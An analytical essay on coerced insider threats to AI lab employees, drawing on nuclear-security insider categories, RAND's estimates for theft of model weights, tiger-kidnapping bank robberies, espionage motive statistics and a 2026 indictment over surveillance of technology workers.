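# Coerced insiders and duress threats against AI lab employees

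## Insiders, threat categories and where coercion fits

A coerced insider is someone who misuses authorized access because another person has threatened them or somebody they care about. Even a loyal, contented employee may copy a file or answer a stranger's questions if refusing seems worse. Much of the vocabulary for describing coerced insiders comes from nuclear security. It is relevant to AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (also called frontier AI developers), because their staff have access to things that criminal groups and foreign governments want.

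Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are the most obvious of these things. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights.

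Labs also hold algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how to build and train models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the RAND framework to this knowledge. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals weights gets one working model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Employees know much of this information from memory, and some of it is short enough to pass on in a conversation.

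An employee who can alter code, training data or safeguards could also do harm without stealing anything. The 2024 RAND study covers only the theft of weights, so its estimates exclude sabotage. Nuclear planners deal with both theft, which they call "unauthorized removal," and "sabotage."

### Insiders and the design basis threat

The standard international text on the subject is *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), a non-binding guide to good practice for states from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It defines an insider as an individual with authorized access to nuclear facilities, activities or sensitive information who could commit a malicious act or help someone else commit one. Because the definition covers anyone who could act, it includes every employee with access, at any level, as well as vendors, contractors, inspectors and emergency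 responders. The IAEA reserves the term "insider adversary" for the few who do act.

Insiders have at least one of three advantages over an outsider: access, authority and knowledge. Access includes remote login as well as physical entry. Authority is the power to carry out operations and direct other people. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who has little physical access to a plant but can issue a counterfeit delivery order. Knowledge can include how to get around the alarms. Any one of these may be enough to do harm. At an AI lab, an infrastructure engineer might have access to the servers that store the weights, while a research lead has the authority to approve other people's access. A researcher with neither may still know the training recipe for the next model.

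States turn such descriptions into requirements through a design basis threat, a written account of the adversaries an operator must design and test its protection against. No facility can defend against everything, so someone has to decide how capable an attacker the operator must plan for, and with how much inside help. The IAEA recommends that state authorities decide this, taking into account the attributes, motivations and categories of insiders. Evaluators then build test scenarios from the design basis threat, so they probably won't test for an adversary the authorities left out.

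### The four categories

The IAEA sorts insiders by what they know and what they are prepared to do. An unwitting insider intends no harm and does not know that an adversary is exploiting them. The typical case is an employee who clicks a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a trusted source.

All other insiders in the scheme act with awareness, intent and motivation. A passive insider only gives an adversary information. An active non-violent insider takes part in the act by stealth or deceit, for instance by ignoring an alarm, opening a door or carrying material out. An active violent insider is also willing to use physical force against people. The IAEA notes that a non-violent insider may become violent as circumstances change.

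The "passive" category fits AI labs poorly. If an insider at a nuclear plant only talks, someone else still has to get past the fences and take the uranium. But a lab employee who explains an unpublished training method has already given away the secret. The mildest kind of adversary in the scheme can therefore steal algorithmic secrets alone, possibly without leaving anything unusual in the access logs.

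The IAEA also predicts how these insiders would behave, though coercion complicates the prediction. A passive insider would likely stop if the probability of being identified were high. An active non-violent insider might risk detection (someone notices the act) but likely not identification (someone knows who did it).

### Is the coerced insider a separate category?

The IAEA guide lists coercion as a motivation, alongside money, ideology, revenge and ego, and adds that motivations can combine. It also says that someone could coerce an insider into committing a malicious act, with blackmail as the only example. The guide's categories come later, and none of them depends on motive. The common claim that nuclear guidance treats coerced insiders as a separate category is therefore wrong for this guide.

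Landers's *Insider Threat*, a set of training slides from a US Department of Energy laboratory, takes a similar approach to the other nuclear material. It divides insiders into passive and active, and active insiders into non-violent and violent. Beside these types, it describes insiders as "internally motivated or externally coerced," so an insider of any type can be coerced. The slides also define coercion more usefully than the IAEA does, as a threat to the insider or their family.

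The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) trains and certifies nuclear security managers. Its *Managing Insider Threats in the Nuclear Industry* concerns people who use their access, authority or knowledge to cause harm or to help others do so. At a WINS workshop, Eggers (2024), in *The Cyber Insider Threat*, separated unwitting insiders from witting ones, who act with awareness, intent and motivation. A coerced engineer would have to count as witting under this definition, harsh as that feels, because the engineer knows what is happening.

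The closest thing to a separate category is in a scholarly work, Bunn's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (2017), which gives "the coerced insider" its own heading alongside the radicalized, the greedy or desperate, and the disgruntled. These headings describe motives, and Bunn classifies actions separately, using the usual passive, non-violent and violent types. Perhaps the common statement began as a loose reading of a list like this one.

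The IAEA leaves each state to describe the insider threats it finds credible, so the requirements of particular national regulators may differ. A state can, for example, include the coerced employee as a distinct adversary in its design basis threat.

### Why the placing matters

Several measures that the IAEA recommends work partly through fear of identification. Access records, tracking of staff movements and the prospect of prosecution may all deter unauthorized activity. These measures have other uses, especially in investigations, but they deter only insiders who care more about staying unidentified than about completing the act.

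Surveillance deters coerced insiders less reliably than insiders who act for money. As a rough model, an insider who acts for money should stop once the expected loss from being identified (the chance of identification multiplied by the harm of losing a job, a career or freedom) exceeds the benefit of finishing. The employer can raise that expected loss by making identification more likely. A coerced insider finishes the act to avoid some harm. If that harm is the death of a child, most parents would rank it above any penalty an employer or a court can impose, so even certain identification would not deter them. More cameras will still help the employer notice the act and perhaps interrupt it.

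The comparison is too simple because it treats identification only as something the insider wants to avoid. For someone under threat, being identified may be the way out, because the police learn about the hostage and the transfer fails for a reason that the coercer cannot blame on the employee. Such a person might act clumsily on purpose or use a duress signal, a covert sign such as a code word or special PIN that shows they are acting under threat. But the coercer may have threatened to punish discovery, which gives the employee reason to be more careful than a thief would be. Two coerced employees could therefore behave in opposite ways, and the IAEA's prediction fits neither of them.

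Coercion may also leave an insider with less time. The IAEA says insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and can spread a theft over months, but a coercer who holds a hostage probably will not wait that long. If so, a coerced insider is more likely to do something abrupt and out of character, which monitoring has a fair chance of catching.

Checks before and during employment have a different weakness: they offer little protection against threats to an employee's family. The IAEA asks employers to look for debts, wage cuts, a desire for revenge, drug or alcohol dependency and severe dissatisfaction, as well as other factors that could expose a person to coercion. Looking for those other factors makes sense for blackmail, which usually depends on a secret, but anyone with a relative can be threatened through that relative. Bunn writes that no background check or monitoring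 program can prevent insiders from acting to protect their families.

Landers argues that insider threats are so rare that predicting exactly who will become one is close to impossible. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 1,000 will turn against the organization for ordinary motives, and that a test catches 95 percent of these people while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. In a workforce of 10,000, the test would flag nine or ten real cases and about 500 innocent people, so about 2 percent of its alarms would be correct. Coerced insiders are even harder to predict, because nobody has threatened them yet when they are tested, and their lives may contain no warning signs.

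There is still a decent case for leaving the categories alone. They describe what guards and software have to stop, which is the same whether someone opens a door out of fear or for money. A coerced person can also be passive, active or violent, so a fifth category would overlap with the existing ones. Landers's arrangement, in which any motive can go with any type of action, seems better than a separate category or a bare entry in a list. It calls for a small correction. When evaluators write a scenario with a coerced insider, they should drop the assumption that the insider gives up when identification becomes likely.

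The IAEA does give coerced employees some attention. It recommends security awareness programs partly because they may reduce the risk of blackmail, extortion and other threats to staff and their families, and it wants these programs to encourage people to report intimidation. But it discusses these employees in the chapter on prevention, as people to protect, and says little about how they would behave as adversaries.

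### One engineer, five versions

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab has legitimate access to model weights and copies them for an outsider. The engineer is a coerced insider, rather than another kind of insider threat, if they knew the copying was unauthorized and did it because of a threat to themselves or to someone they care about.

In the first version, somebody bribes the engineer, who becomes an active non-violent insider motivated by money. Financial hardship alone does not make this coercion. Bunn recounts the case of Leonid Smirnov, who was under no threat when he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from a Russian facility in 1992. He took it a little at a time because prices had risen faster than his salary and he wanted to buy his family a refrigerator.

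In the second version, the engineer is an unwitting insider, believing that the request comes from a colleague authorized to make it. Other cases are harder to classify. RAND (2024) points out that an adversary can pose as anybody and tailor the story to the employee's convictions. An engineer who thinks the lab is too secretive might knowingly leak weights to an intelligence service posing as a transparency campaign. This engineer has not been coerced, but is not unwitting either, because they know the leak is unauthorized even though they are wrong about who is receiving the weights.

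Blackmail is the third version of coercion. Someone threatens to expose an affair, for example, or an earlier breach of the rules, which would harm the employee's reputation or livelihood. The IAEA's example of coercion is of this type. Sometimes the adversary creates the leverage by talking the employee into a minor infraction and later threatening to report it. The employee's best protection is to tell the employer about the infraction early, which people will do only if they expect a reasonable response.

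In the fourth version, a caller tells the engineer that he is holding the engineer's brother. This is the clearest case of coercion. It is still coercion if the caller is lying, because coercion depends on the threat as the engineer understands it. An engineer who acts on the lie has been both deceived and coerced. A state uses coercion by proxy when it pressures a person abroad by threatening or punishing relatives within its reach.

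In the fifth version, which is the hardest, an official of a foreign government orders the engineer to hand over the weights and cites a law that obliges citizens to help. RAND counts threats of legal harm as extortion and gives the power to jail people as an example of a state's leverage. On that view, an engineer who complies only because refusal means prison is a coerced insider, even if the order is valid in the country that issued it. An engineer who obeys the same order out of loyalty to that country is acting from ideology. An employer could not tell the two cases apart from the logs.

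A lawful order to the lab itself belongs in a separate category. RAND has an entry for access that an organization's leaders approve, and its example is Carnivore, an internet wiretap that the FBI operated under court authorization. An engineer who carries out such an order on the employer's instructions is not misusing access.

A case may change from one type to another. An engineer who took money in March may want to stop in June and find that the payer has turned to threats. The engineer is then a coerced insider, but having taken the money makes it much harder to ask for help.

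### Extortion among the ways to steal model weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at model weights, in nine groups. Most concern software, networks, buildings or suppliers. Extortion is in the "human intelligence" group, along with bribes and cooperation, placing trained candidates in jobs, financial or legal leverage over the organization, and access that the organization approves. RAND defines extortion broadly to include physical, legal and financial harm, and threats against friends and family as well as the employee.

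For each vector RAND estimated how likely five types of attacker are to succeed, on a scale from 1 to 5. It also defined five security levels, one for each type of attacker. The results for extortion are these:

| Type of attacker | Resources for one operation | Extortion score | Chance of success | Level meant to stop this attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | 1 | Up to 20% | SL1 |
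| Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | 1 | Up to 20% | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | 4 | 60–80% | SL3 |
| Leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | 4 | 60–80% | SL4 |
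| The same institutions, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | 5 | Over 80% | SL5 |

Bribes get the same five scores. An armed break-in gets 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4, so the experts thought a crime syndicate was much more likely to succeed by threatening an employee than by assaulting the building.

These percentages describe a single operation against an average technology company with only basic security, equivalent to SL1. A well-defended lab should do better. "Success" means that the attack brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain, and the scores reflect the most capable actor within each type. The table therefore does not show that a given lab has a 60 to 80 percent chance of losing its weights through extortion.

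The numbers come from expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors. The scores are a rounded "center of mass" of their answers. The experts largely agreed about hacking, but their answers on human intelligence varied widely. The ranking is probably more trustworthy than the percentages, and the jump between the second and third rows is the most informative part of the table.

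The low scores in the first two rows seem slightly at odds with RAND's own observation that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten them. They can both be true, since frightening someone is much easier than obtaining model weights by doing so. But the employee suffers from the threat whether or not the theft succeeds.

According to RAND, a system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs. SL2 adds most opportunistic professionals, SL3 adds crime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 adds most standard operations by leading state-level institutions. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations. It presents the levels as benchmarks for calibration, not as a standard. Like a design basis threat, they tie a set of protections to a described adversary, but no state authority backs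 them.

The important step for extortion is from SL2 to SL3. RAND assigns a protective measure to the lowest level at which the matching attackers score above 1, and extortion first does so in the third row. SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds an insider threat program, fewer people with access to the weights, software interfaces that make copying difficult, and approval of sensitive actions by several people. The classic form of such approval is the two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to take part in a sensitive action. A threshold scheme does something similar with cryptography by splitting a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them, but no fewer, can use it.

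Reaching SL3 does not mean that a lab has dealt with coerced insiders, though. RAND puts insiders in the same row as crime syndicates because defending against them takes comparable investment, and it assumes the insider has good access and modest resources. An employee threatened by a foreign intelligence service has an insider's access with a state's resources behind them, so this threat belongs in one of the bottom two rows. RAND also mostly assumes that the state is foreign and working in secret. It warns that labs will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power domestically.

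An adversary seeking algorithmic secrets can target more people than one seeking weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep extortion in their expanded list of 44 vectors, and the experts at their 2025 workshop consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. One of the new vectors is the former employee, whom an adversary may bribe or extort. A lab can cut off an engineer's access to weights on their last day, but the engineer still remembers how the lab trained its models and so may remain worth threatening for as long as that knowledge is valuable.

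## Recorded cases of employees forced to help criminals or spies

RAND's experts estimated that criminal groups and foreign states had a good chance of getting closer to model weights by threatening an employee. AI labs are too new to have much of a record to check those estimates against, but banks and intelligence agencies have dealt with coerced employees for decades. Thieves who take millions from a guarded site with an insider's help have usually forced the insider to cooperate, but very few of the Americans known to have spied did so under threat.

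Part of this difference is real, because robbers and spy agencies want different things from an employee, and part comes from how researchers collect their cases.

### The Northern Bank robbery

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals seize a hostage and make someone else commit a crime to get the hostage back. The name refers to the way the criminals stalk their victims beforehand. The method developed from the Irish Republican Army (IRA) tactic of taking hostages to force other people to plant car bombs.

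The best-known case is the robbery of Northern Bank in Belfast in December 2004. The bank was then the largest retail bank in Northern Ireland and kept a large store of cash at its headquarters. It had a two-person rule, which Bunn describes as requiring two managers to work together to open the vault, so the robbers took both managers' families hostage.

On the night of Sunday 19 December, armed men went to the homes of two bank officials, Chris Ward and his supervisor, Kevin McMullan. The men who came for McMullan wore police uniforms. The gang drove Ward to McMullan's house and left gunmen guarding Ward's family. They took McMullan's wife to another location. The gang left at six in the morning, after telling both men to go to work as usual.

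On Monday the two officials told their colleagues to go home early, as the gang had ordered. Ward walked out with £1 million in a bag and handed it to one of the robbers at a nearby bus stop, apparently to test whether anyone would step in, and nobody did. After closing time the two men moved crates of banknotes from the basement to the bay where vans normally collected cash, and told the security staff that they were taking out rubbish. The guards let the gang's van in, and it later returned for a second load. Ward and McMullan then locked up, set the alarms and left.

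The gunmen stayed with Ward's family until about nine that evening. Around the same time, the gang released McMullan's wife in a forest, and she found her way to a house and raised the alarm. She needed treatment for hypothermia. Ward called the police at eleven, following the gang's last instruction. This was about a day after the armed men first arrived and hours after the gang took the money.

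The bank's controls worked as designed. Two officials opened the vault together, as the rules required. Colleagues who might have noticed something obeyed a supervisor who had the authority to send them home. The guards believed two people they knew. The alarms protected the building against a break-in, but the people who had just emptied the vault set them that night. Each control relied on Ward or McMullan being free to refuse, so the gang needed to reach only those two men.

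A check by someone the gang had not reached might have stopped the theft. For example, the bank could have required a person at another site to confirm the collection before any vehicle entered the bay. But the gang may harm the hostages if that person openly refuses, so a bank that adds this check also has to decide how the person should handle a refusal.

The gang took £26.5 million, of which about £16.5 million was in new Northern Bank notes, £5.5 million in used Northern Bank notes and £4.5 million in used notes from other banks. The bank announced the serial numbers of the new notes at once. It then replaced its own notes, which made much of the haul hard to spend. The police and the British and Irish governments blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied it. Courts later convicted several people of other crimes uncovered in the investigation, including money laundering, but nobody of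 the robbery itself.

In November 2005 the police arrested Ward, and prosecutors charged him with taking part in the robbery. Their case relied mainly on a change in the work rota that they found suspicious, but also on his behaviour and discrepancies in his statements. Ward complained that the police had held him for longer than the gang had held his family. At the trial in 2008, the prosecution accepted that managers had changed the rota by chance and offered no evidence, and the judge acquitted him.

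The police had reason to investigate Ward, since a willing accomplice would have told much the same story. But any employee who followed the news learned that a person can spend years under suspicion after obeying a kidnapper. An employer who wants staff to report threats early has to convince them that this won't happen to them, and a promise in a staff handbook may not be enough.

### Tonbridge and Dublin

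Fourteen months later a gang stole almost £53 million from a depot in Tonbridge, England, run by the security company Securitas. It remains the largest cash robbery in British history. The gang abducted the depot's manager and his family on the evening of 21 February 2006, tricked their way into the building that night and tied up 14 workers at gunpoint. They left another £154 million behind because they had no way to carry it.

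The Northern Bank robbers never had to enter the vault themselves, whereas the Securitas gang used the hostages to get through the door and then relied on guns. The Securitas gang had also placed a willing insider at the depot beforehand. Anyone planning for coerced employees should expect a willing insider as well, because a gang first has to find out whom to threaten, and a colleague can tell them.

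The third case shows that the target need not be as senior as the officials in Belfast, provided they have enough access. In February 2009 criminals made Shane Travers, a 24-year-old junior employee of the Bank of Ireland, remove €7.6 million from the bank's cash centre in Dublin while they held his girlfriend and two other people. Ireland's justice minister, Dermot Ahern, criticised the bank for not following "established protocols", because the police learned of the raid only after the money had gone.

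The minister's complaint is partly fair, because banks in Ireland knew about tiger kidnappings by 2009 and had agreed what to do. But to follow the protocol, staff have to bring in the police while a colleague's family is in danger, and the colleague may be begging them not to. They are unlikely to do this unless they have practised it and believe that the police will act quietly.

### Spies who acted under threat

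The most useful numbers on espionage come from *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research center. It covers 209 Americans involved in espionage or closely related crimes, including leaks to the press, illegal exports and the theft of trade secrets for a foreign state. Most had passed or tried to pass national defense information to a foreign government.

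Besides people convicted of espionage, the sample includes people who died or defected before trial, received immunity or pleaded guilty to lesser charges, as long as there was clear evidence of espionage. PERSEREC's coders worked from newspapers, books and other open sources, using a detailed codebook. When someone had several motives, the coders ranked them as primary, secondary or tertiary. Herbig calls this ranking subjective because the coders relied on written accounts and did not interview the spies.

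Herbig sorts people by when they began spying, which may be long before anyone caught them. The results for coercion are these:

| Began spying | People | Coercion was the only or main motive | Coercion was a motive of any strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 5 (7%) | 7 (10%) |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 0 | 2 (3%) |
| All years | 209 | 5 (2%) | 11 (5%) |

The last column gives percentages of people. Herbig gives 7, 2 and 2 percent for the three periods because she divides by the total number of motives, and many people had more than one.

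By the same count, money was at least part of the motive for 136 of the 209, and divided loyalties (commitment to another country or cause) for 65. Forty people spied partly to please somebody, such as a spouse, a lover or a handler (the intelligence officer who manages a spy), so personal relationships drew Americans into espionage more often through affection than through fear.

The figure for recent decades is a little higher if we exclude volunteers, whom nobody had to coerce. About 60 percent of those who began after 1990 volunteered, leaving roughly 27 recruits. If both coerced people were among these recruits, coercion affected about 7 percent of them. This is still a small share, and the number of coerced people could easily have been none or four instead of two.

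Herbig attributes the decline to two changes. Communist governments could threaten people in the West through relatives who were unable to leave Eastern Europe, but this became much harder after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. Growing acceptance of homosexuality in the United States also weakened what had been a standard form of blackmail. Both explanations involve changes in circumstances rather than in people's courage, so other circumstances could make other threats effective. Herbig thinks that terrorist groups might one day coerce people with violence.

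Soviet intelligence officers blackmailed John Vassall, a clerk who went to Moscow in 1954 to work for the naval attaché at the British embassy. They arranged a party, photographed him having sex with men and threatened to expose him. Sex between men was then a crime in both Britain and the Soviet Union. Vassall gave them secrets in Moscow and continued to spy after he returned to London to work at the Admiralty. The police arrested him in 1962, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

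The Soviet officers' blackmail worked largely because Vassall could have lost his career, and perhaps been prosecuted under British law, if he had told the embassy. He also accepted money from them, which makes his motive hard to classify. A researcher might record coercion as the main motive and money as a second one. Coercion may also explain why he started spying, while money and habit explain more of the later years.

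### Why intelligence services seldom need threats

Spies rarely report being threatened, even though threats worked well on the bank officials. I would have expected more such reports, at least from the Cold War. One reason there are so few is that intelligence services have easier ways to recruit.

Gregg Bergersen, one of the Americans in Herbig's study, was a Pentagon weapons analyst who was thinking about leaving for a better-paid consulting job. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for a Chinese contact, befriended him in 2006. Kuo took him to restaurants, paid for trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there, and spoke of making him a partner in a defense consulting firm. He told Bergersen that the information was going to Taiwan. Kuo never needed to threaten Bergersen, whose fear was of the law. An FBI camera later recorded Bergersen in a rental car, worrying aloud that he would go to jail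 if anyone found out, as Kuo paid him for a look at a classified report.

A spy is also most valuable over a long period, whereas a bank robber needs an employee's cooperation only until the robbery is over. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army research center, supplied documents to an Israeli official for about six years. Herbig quotes a CIA study that describes good handling as a way to reassure and steady the spy so that the spying can continue. Someone acting under threat is poorly suited to this, because they always have a reason to go to the authorities and may hand over as little as they can.

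This suggests that coercion should be more common when an adversary can get everything it wants in one visit than when it wants a source for years. The evidence fits this pattern but does not prove it, because bank robbers and intelligence officers also differ in other ways, including how willing they are to hurt people.

It also explains how RAND's experts could give extortion and bribery the same scores even though money is about twelve times as common as coercion in Herbig's data. The experts assumed an attempt when they scored each method. Herbig's figures depend on how often adversaries chose each method, how often it worked, and who came to light afterwards, so a method that works well can still be rare in the data.

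### Cryptocurrency holders and their relatives

Cryptocurrency has given criminals a newer group of people to threaten for profit. Anyone who controls the secret key to an account can send its coins anywhere within minutes, often without anyone else's approval.

In January 2025 kidnappers seized David Balland, a co-founder of the French company Ledger, and his partner from their home in central France. Ledger makes devices that store cryptocurrency keys. The kidnappers cut off one of Balland's fingers and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency from another Ledger co-founder. French police freed Balland the next day and found his partner soon afterwards.

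Balland was a hostage rather than a coerced insider, because his kidnappers wanted money from his associates and did not ask him to misuse his access to Ledger's systems. His case is still a warning to technology companies, and is often cited as one, because it shows that criminals will use extreme violence against people for their public connection with a valuable technology. Criminals also target relatives. In May 2025, attackers in Paris tried to drag the daughter and young grandson of Pierre Noizat, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Paymium, into a van, but the family and passers-by fought them off.

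Jameson Lopp, an American security engineer, keeps the best-known public list of physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders, compiled largely from news reports and court cases. The list is useful for learning what forms the attacks take, but it is a poor measure of risk. It includes only attacks that became public, and many victims would rather not reveal that they own coins. A rise from one year to the next may reflect more attacks, more holders or more press coverage. Nobody knows how many people hold enough cryptocurrency to attract a kidnapper, so the list can't be used to calculate how often such people are attacked. It also mixes ransom demands and home robberies with cases in which criminals want an employee to give them access to a company's accounts, and only this last type involves a coerced insider.

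### Why the counts disagree

Bunn cites a 2014 study in which Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examined major thefts from guarded buildings and transports. Each theft was worth millions of dollars, and none involved nuclear material. Coerced insiders were "by far the most common type" of insider in these thefts.

Hoffman and associates found nearly the opposite in a 1990 report for the US Department of Energy on 62 insider crimes in other industries. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten, 2019), a paper on the security of nuclear command systems, describes the report. Money was the motive for 85 percent of the insiders who conspired with outsiders, 92 percent of those who conspired with other insiders and 68 percent of those who acted alone. Most of the remaining lone insiders acted out of emotional disturbance, including anger at their employer. Coercion could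 therefore account for at most 15 percent of the insiders who conspired with outsiders, and other motives must account for some of that share.

Better locks and alarms may have made employees more attractive targets for criminals between 1990 and 2014. *Reducing Insider Risk*, from the British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), argues that recruiting insiders becomes more appealing as organisations improve their physical and computer security. The guidance is based on CPNI's 2013 study of insider cases from Britain and other countries, but it gives no count of those who acted under threat.

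However, I think the choice of cases explains more. A study of large thefts will include Ward, McMullan and the Securitas manager, but a study of offenders will leave them out because no court convicted them. Employees are therefore less likely to appear in a study of offenders the more obvious the coercion was.

The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) analyzes about 1,100 people from the insider cases collected by the institute, which is part of Carnegie Mellon University. It covers only "malicious" insiders in American cases with public information, mostly from federal criminal courts, and excludes cases that were dismissed or settled. Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of these insiders, or 14 percent. This figure includes bribes and does not separate threats from other inducements, so outsiders coerced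 at most 14 percent of the insiders, and probably far fewer. However, the collection would leave out most employees who acted under threat of death, because they would rarely count as malicious.

The Sandia result is biased in the other direction. It describes very large thefts that succeeded well enough to become known, and these are the thefts for which kidnapping a family is worth the trouble, so it doesn't show that bank employees face a high risk of coercion. If, for example, 1,000 guarded sites suffered ten huge thefts in a decade and six involved a coerced employee, coercion would be the most common way for insiders to take part in such thefts, yet at least 994 sites would have had no such case.

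An AI lab that wants to know what a serious theft would look like should give more weight to the Sandia finding. None of these collections can show how many of its staff are likely to face a threat this year, though all of them suggest that the number is small.

### Cases that nobody records

Espionage can stay hidden for decades. Kadish stopped supplying documents in 1985, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2008. Herbig's most recent group is therefore probably incomplete, and she writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the authorities have not disclosed or discovered.

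Missing cases distort the share of coerced spies only if coerced spies are more or less likely than others to become known. They may be harder to catch because they lack the usual warning signs, or easier because they act under stress. If they were only a third as likely as others to become known, Herbig's 11 cases would correspond to 33, and the true share would be about 14 percent instead of 5. Coercion would still be a much less common motive than money.

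The records also omit people who refuse. An employee who immediately reports a threat to the security office commits no espionage, so Herbig has no reason to count them. No one counts the threats that employees ignore, either, so these records can't be used to calculate how often coercion works, the rate RAND's experts were trying to estimate.

Most people seem not to report even mild approaches. In an experiment described in *Economic Espionage*, researchers at the American non-profit MITRE sent employees three increasingly explicit messages modelled on those that foreign recruiters had used. No more than 39 percent of the employees reported them. The experiment did not test threats, which are very different from suspicious messages. Still, someone under threat has at least one strong reason for silence that these employees lacked, since they had nothing to hide and nobody had told them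 to keep quiet.

Some preparations for coercion may never lead to a crime. In November 2015, people linked to the Islamic State filmed the home of a senior official at SCK-CEN, Belgium's largest nuclear research center, for about ten hours. The center holds tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The purpose of the filming is still unknown, but Bunn thinks the people behind it may have been planning to kidnap the official's family and force the official to help them. If so, no collection of insider crimes would include the plan, because the official never did anything wrong.

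False claims of coercion inflate the count. Someone facing years in prison has a strong reason to say that a foreign agent threatened them, and there may be no witness to contradict it. Herbig notes that spies tend to judge their own past generously once caught, and that for some the only evidence of motive is what they said afterwards. She prefers evidence from the time of the crime. Even with such evidence, whether a case counts as coerced may depend on which stage of it the coder considers, as it does with Vassall.

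Investigators who have seen many false claims of duress will also sometimes reject a true one, and this mistake may be more harmful than believing a false one. In Ward's case, prosecutors mistook a hostage's relative for a robber and did not drop the charge for almost three years. A record made at the time of the threat would help both sides, so employers have a practical reason to give staff an easy and private way to make one.

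Researchers classifying spies' motives could also mistake pressure for loyalty. At least 31 of the 67 Americans who began spying after 1990 had relatives abroad, but coercion was recorded as a motive for only two people in that group. Foreign governments may seldom have threatened those relatives, or some of the spies may have felt an unspoken threat that was recorded as divided loyalties. The published figures fit either explanation, so they offer little reassurance about states that do pressure people through their families.

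### How much of this applies to AI labs

The bank cases depended on one or two people being able to release something valuable as part of their ordinary work. Some AI labs will have engineers who can likewise copy a model's weights on their own. If a lab requires two people to do this, an adversary who can find both must seize two families instead of one. That is a real obstacle for a small gang but, as the Northern Bank case shows, not for a large one. The rule would be stronger if the second person were hard to predict or worked in another city.

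Weights are also easier to carry than cash. The Securitas gang left behind nearly three times as much money as it took because banknotes are bulky. A thief who gets a copy of the weights out of the building takes all of their value, though the transfer may be slow and conspicuous on a well-monitored network.

Copying weights could take hours or days, so it is more like a robbery than long-term spying. If coercion works worst for long-term spying, Herbig's 5 percent should give a lab little reassurance about the theft of weights. The figure is probably a better guide to the theft of algorithmic secrets, at least when an adversary wants regular news of a lab's research. A frightened researcher might still give up a single training method in an afternoon.

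Stolen model weights are harder to use than stolen money. A robber can spend used banknotes the same day, and a thief can move stolen cryptocurrency within minutes. Running stolen weights takes chips and expertise, which should rule out most of the gangs that kidnap bank employees and leave states, rival companies and criminals who have a buyer. A gang could also demand a ransom from the lab for not publishing the weights. That would require no chips, but the gang would have to collect the money while the police were looking for it.

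Northern Bank could make some of its stolen money worthless by replacing its notes. An AI lab has no comparable remedy, because a stolen copy of a model keeps working whatever the lab does to the original. The bank could also count its loss the morning after the Belfast robbery, whereas a lab may not notice a theft because copying leaves the original in place. An engineer who has copied weights under threat may be the only person at the lab who knows about it, and the lab's best chance of finding out is for that engineer to feel safe enough to report it.

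## Threats and surveillance against staff of AI and technology companies

To coerce an employee, someone must first find out who has access, where that person lives and whom they would want to protect. In the Belfast robbery, this preparation became known only after the money was gone. In October 2026, the FBI arrested a man who had allegedly been collecting this kind of information about employees of an American technology company. The court documents describe his work in unusual detail.

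Someone who watches or threatens a technology worker may want to use the worker's access, steal data without the worker's help, or frighten people into giving up the work. A report of surveillance or threats is therefore not enough to show that someone was trying to coerce an insider. Defenders need to distinguish these motives because a coercer needs the employee to keep their job and their colleagues' trust until the theft is done, while someone who wants the work to stop may have no use for the employee's access.

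### The case against Igor D'iu

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026) lists four charges against Igor D'iu: conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one without notifying the Attorney General, interstate stalking, and fraud with identity documents. D'iu first appeared in court on 2 November and was still in custody on 18 November, when the department announced the indictment. The next hearing was scheduled for 24 November. A grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's side, so everything in the indictment is an allegation.

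The department did not name the company. Martin (2026) reports in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* that the company is understood to be Palantir, whose data analysis software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia.

According to investigators, D'iu's handlers recruited him through Telegram. He traveled from Russia through Istanbul to Mexico and crossed the US border illegally in the summer of 2026. He told investigators his handlers had said that he was working for "the Motherland" and that the company was a target because it was helping Ukraine. Couriers brought him three payments of $15,000 in cash.

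That comes to $45,000, excluding equipment and the handlers' time, which is near the bottom of the range RAND assumed for a crime syndicate's operation. Watching employees' homes is evidently cheap for a state, though obtaining anything valuable would take much more than surveillance.

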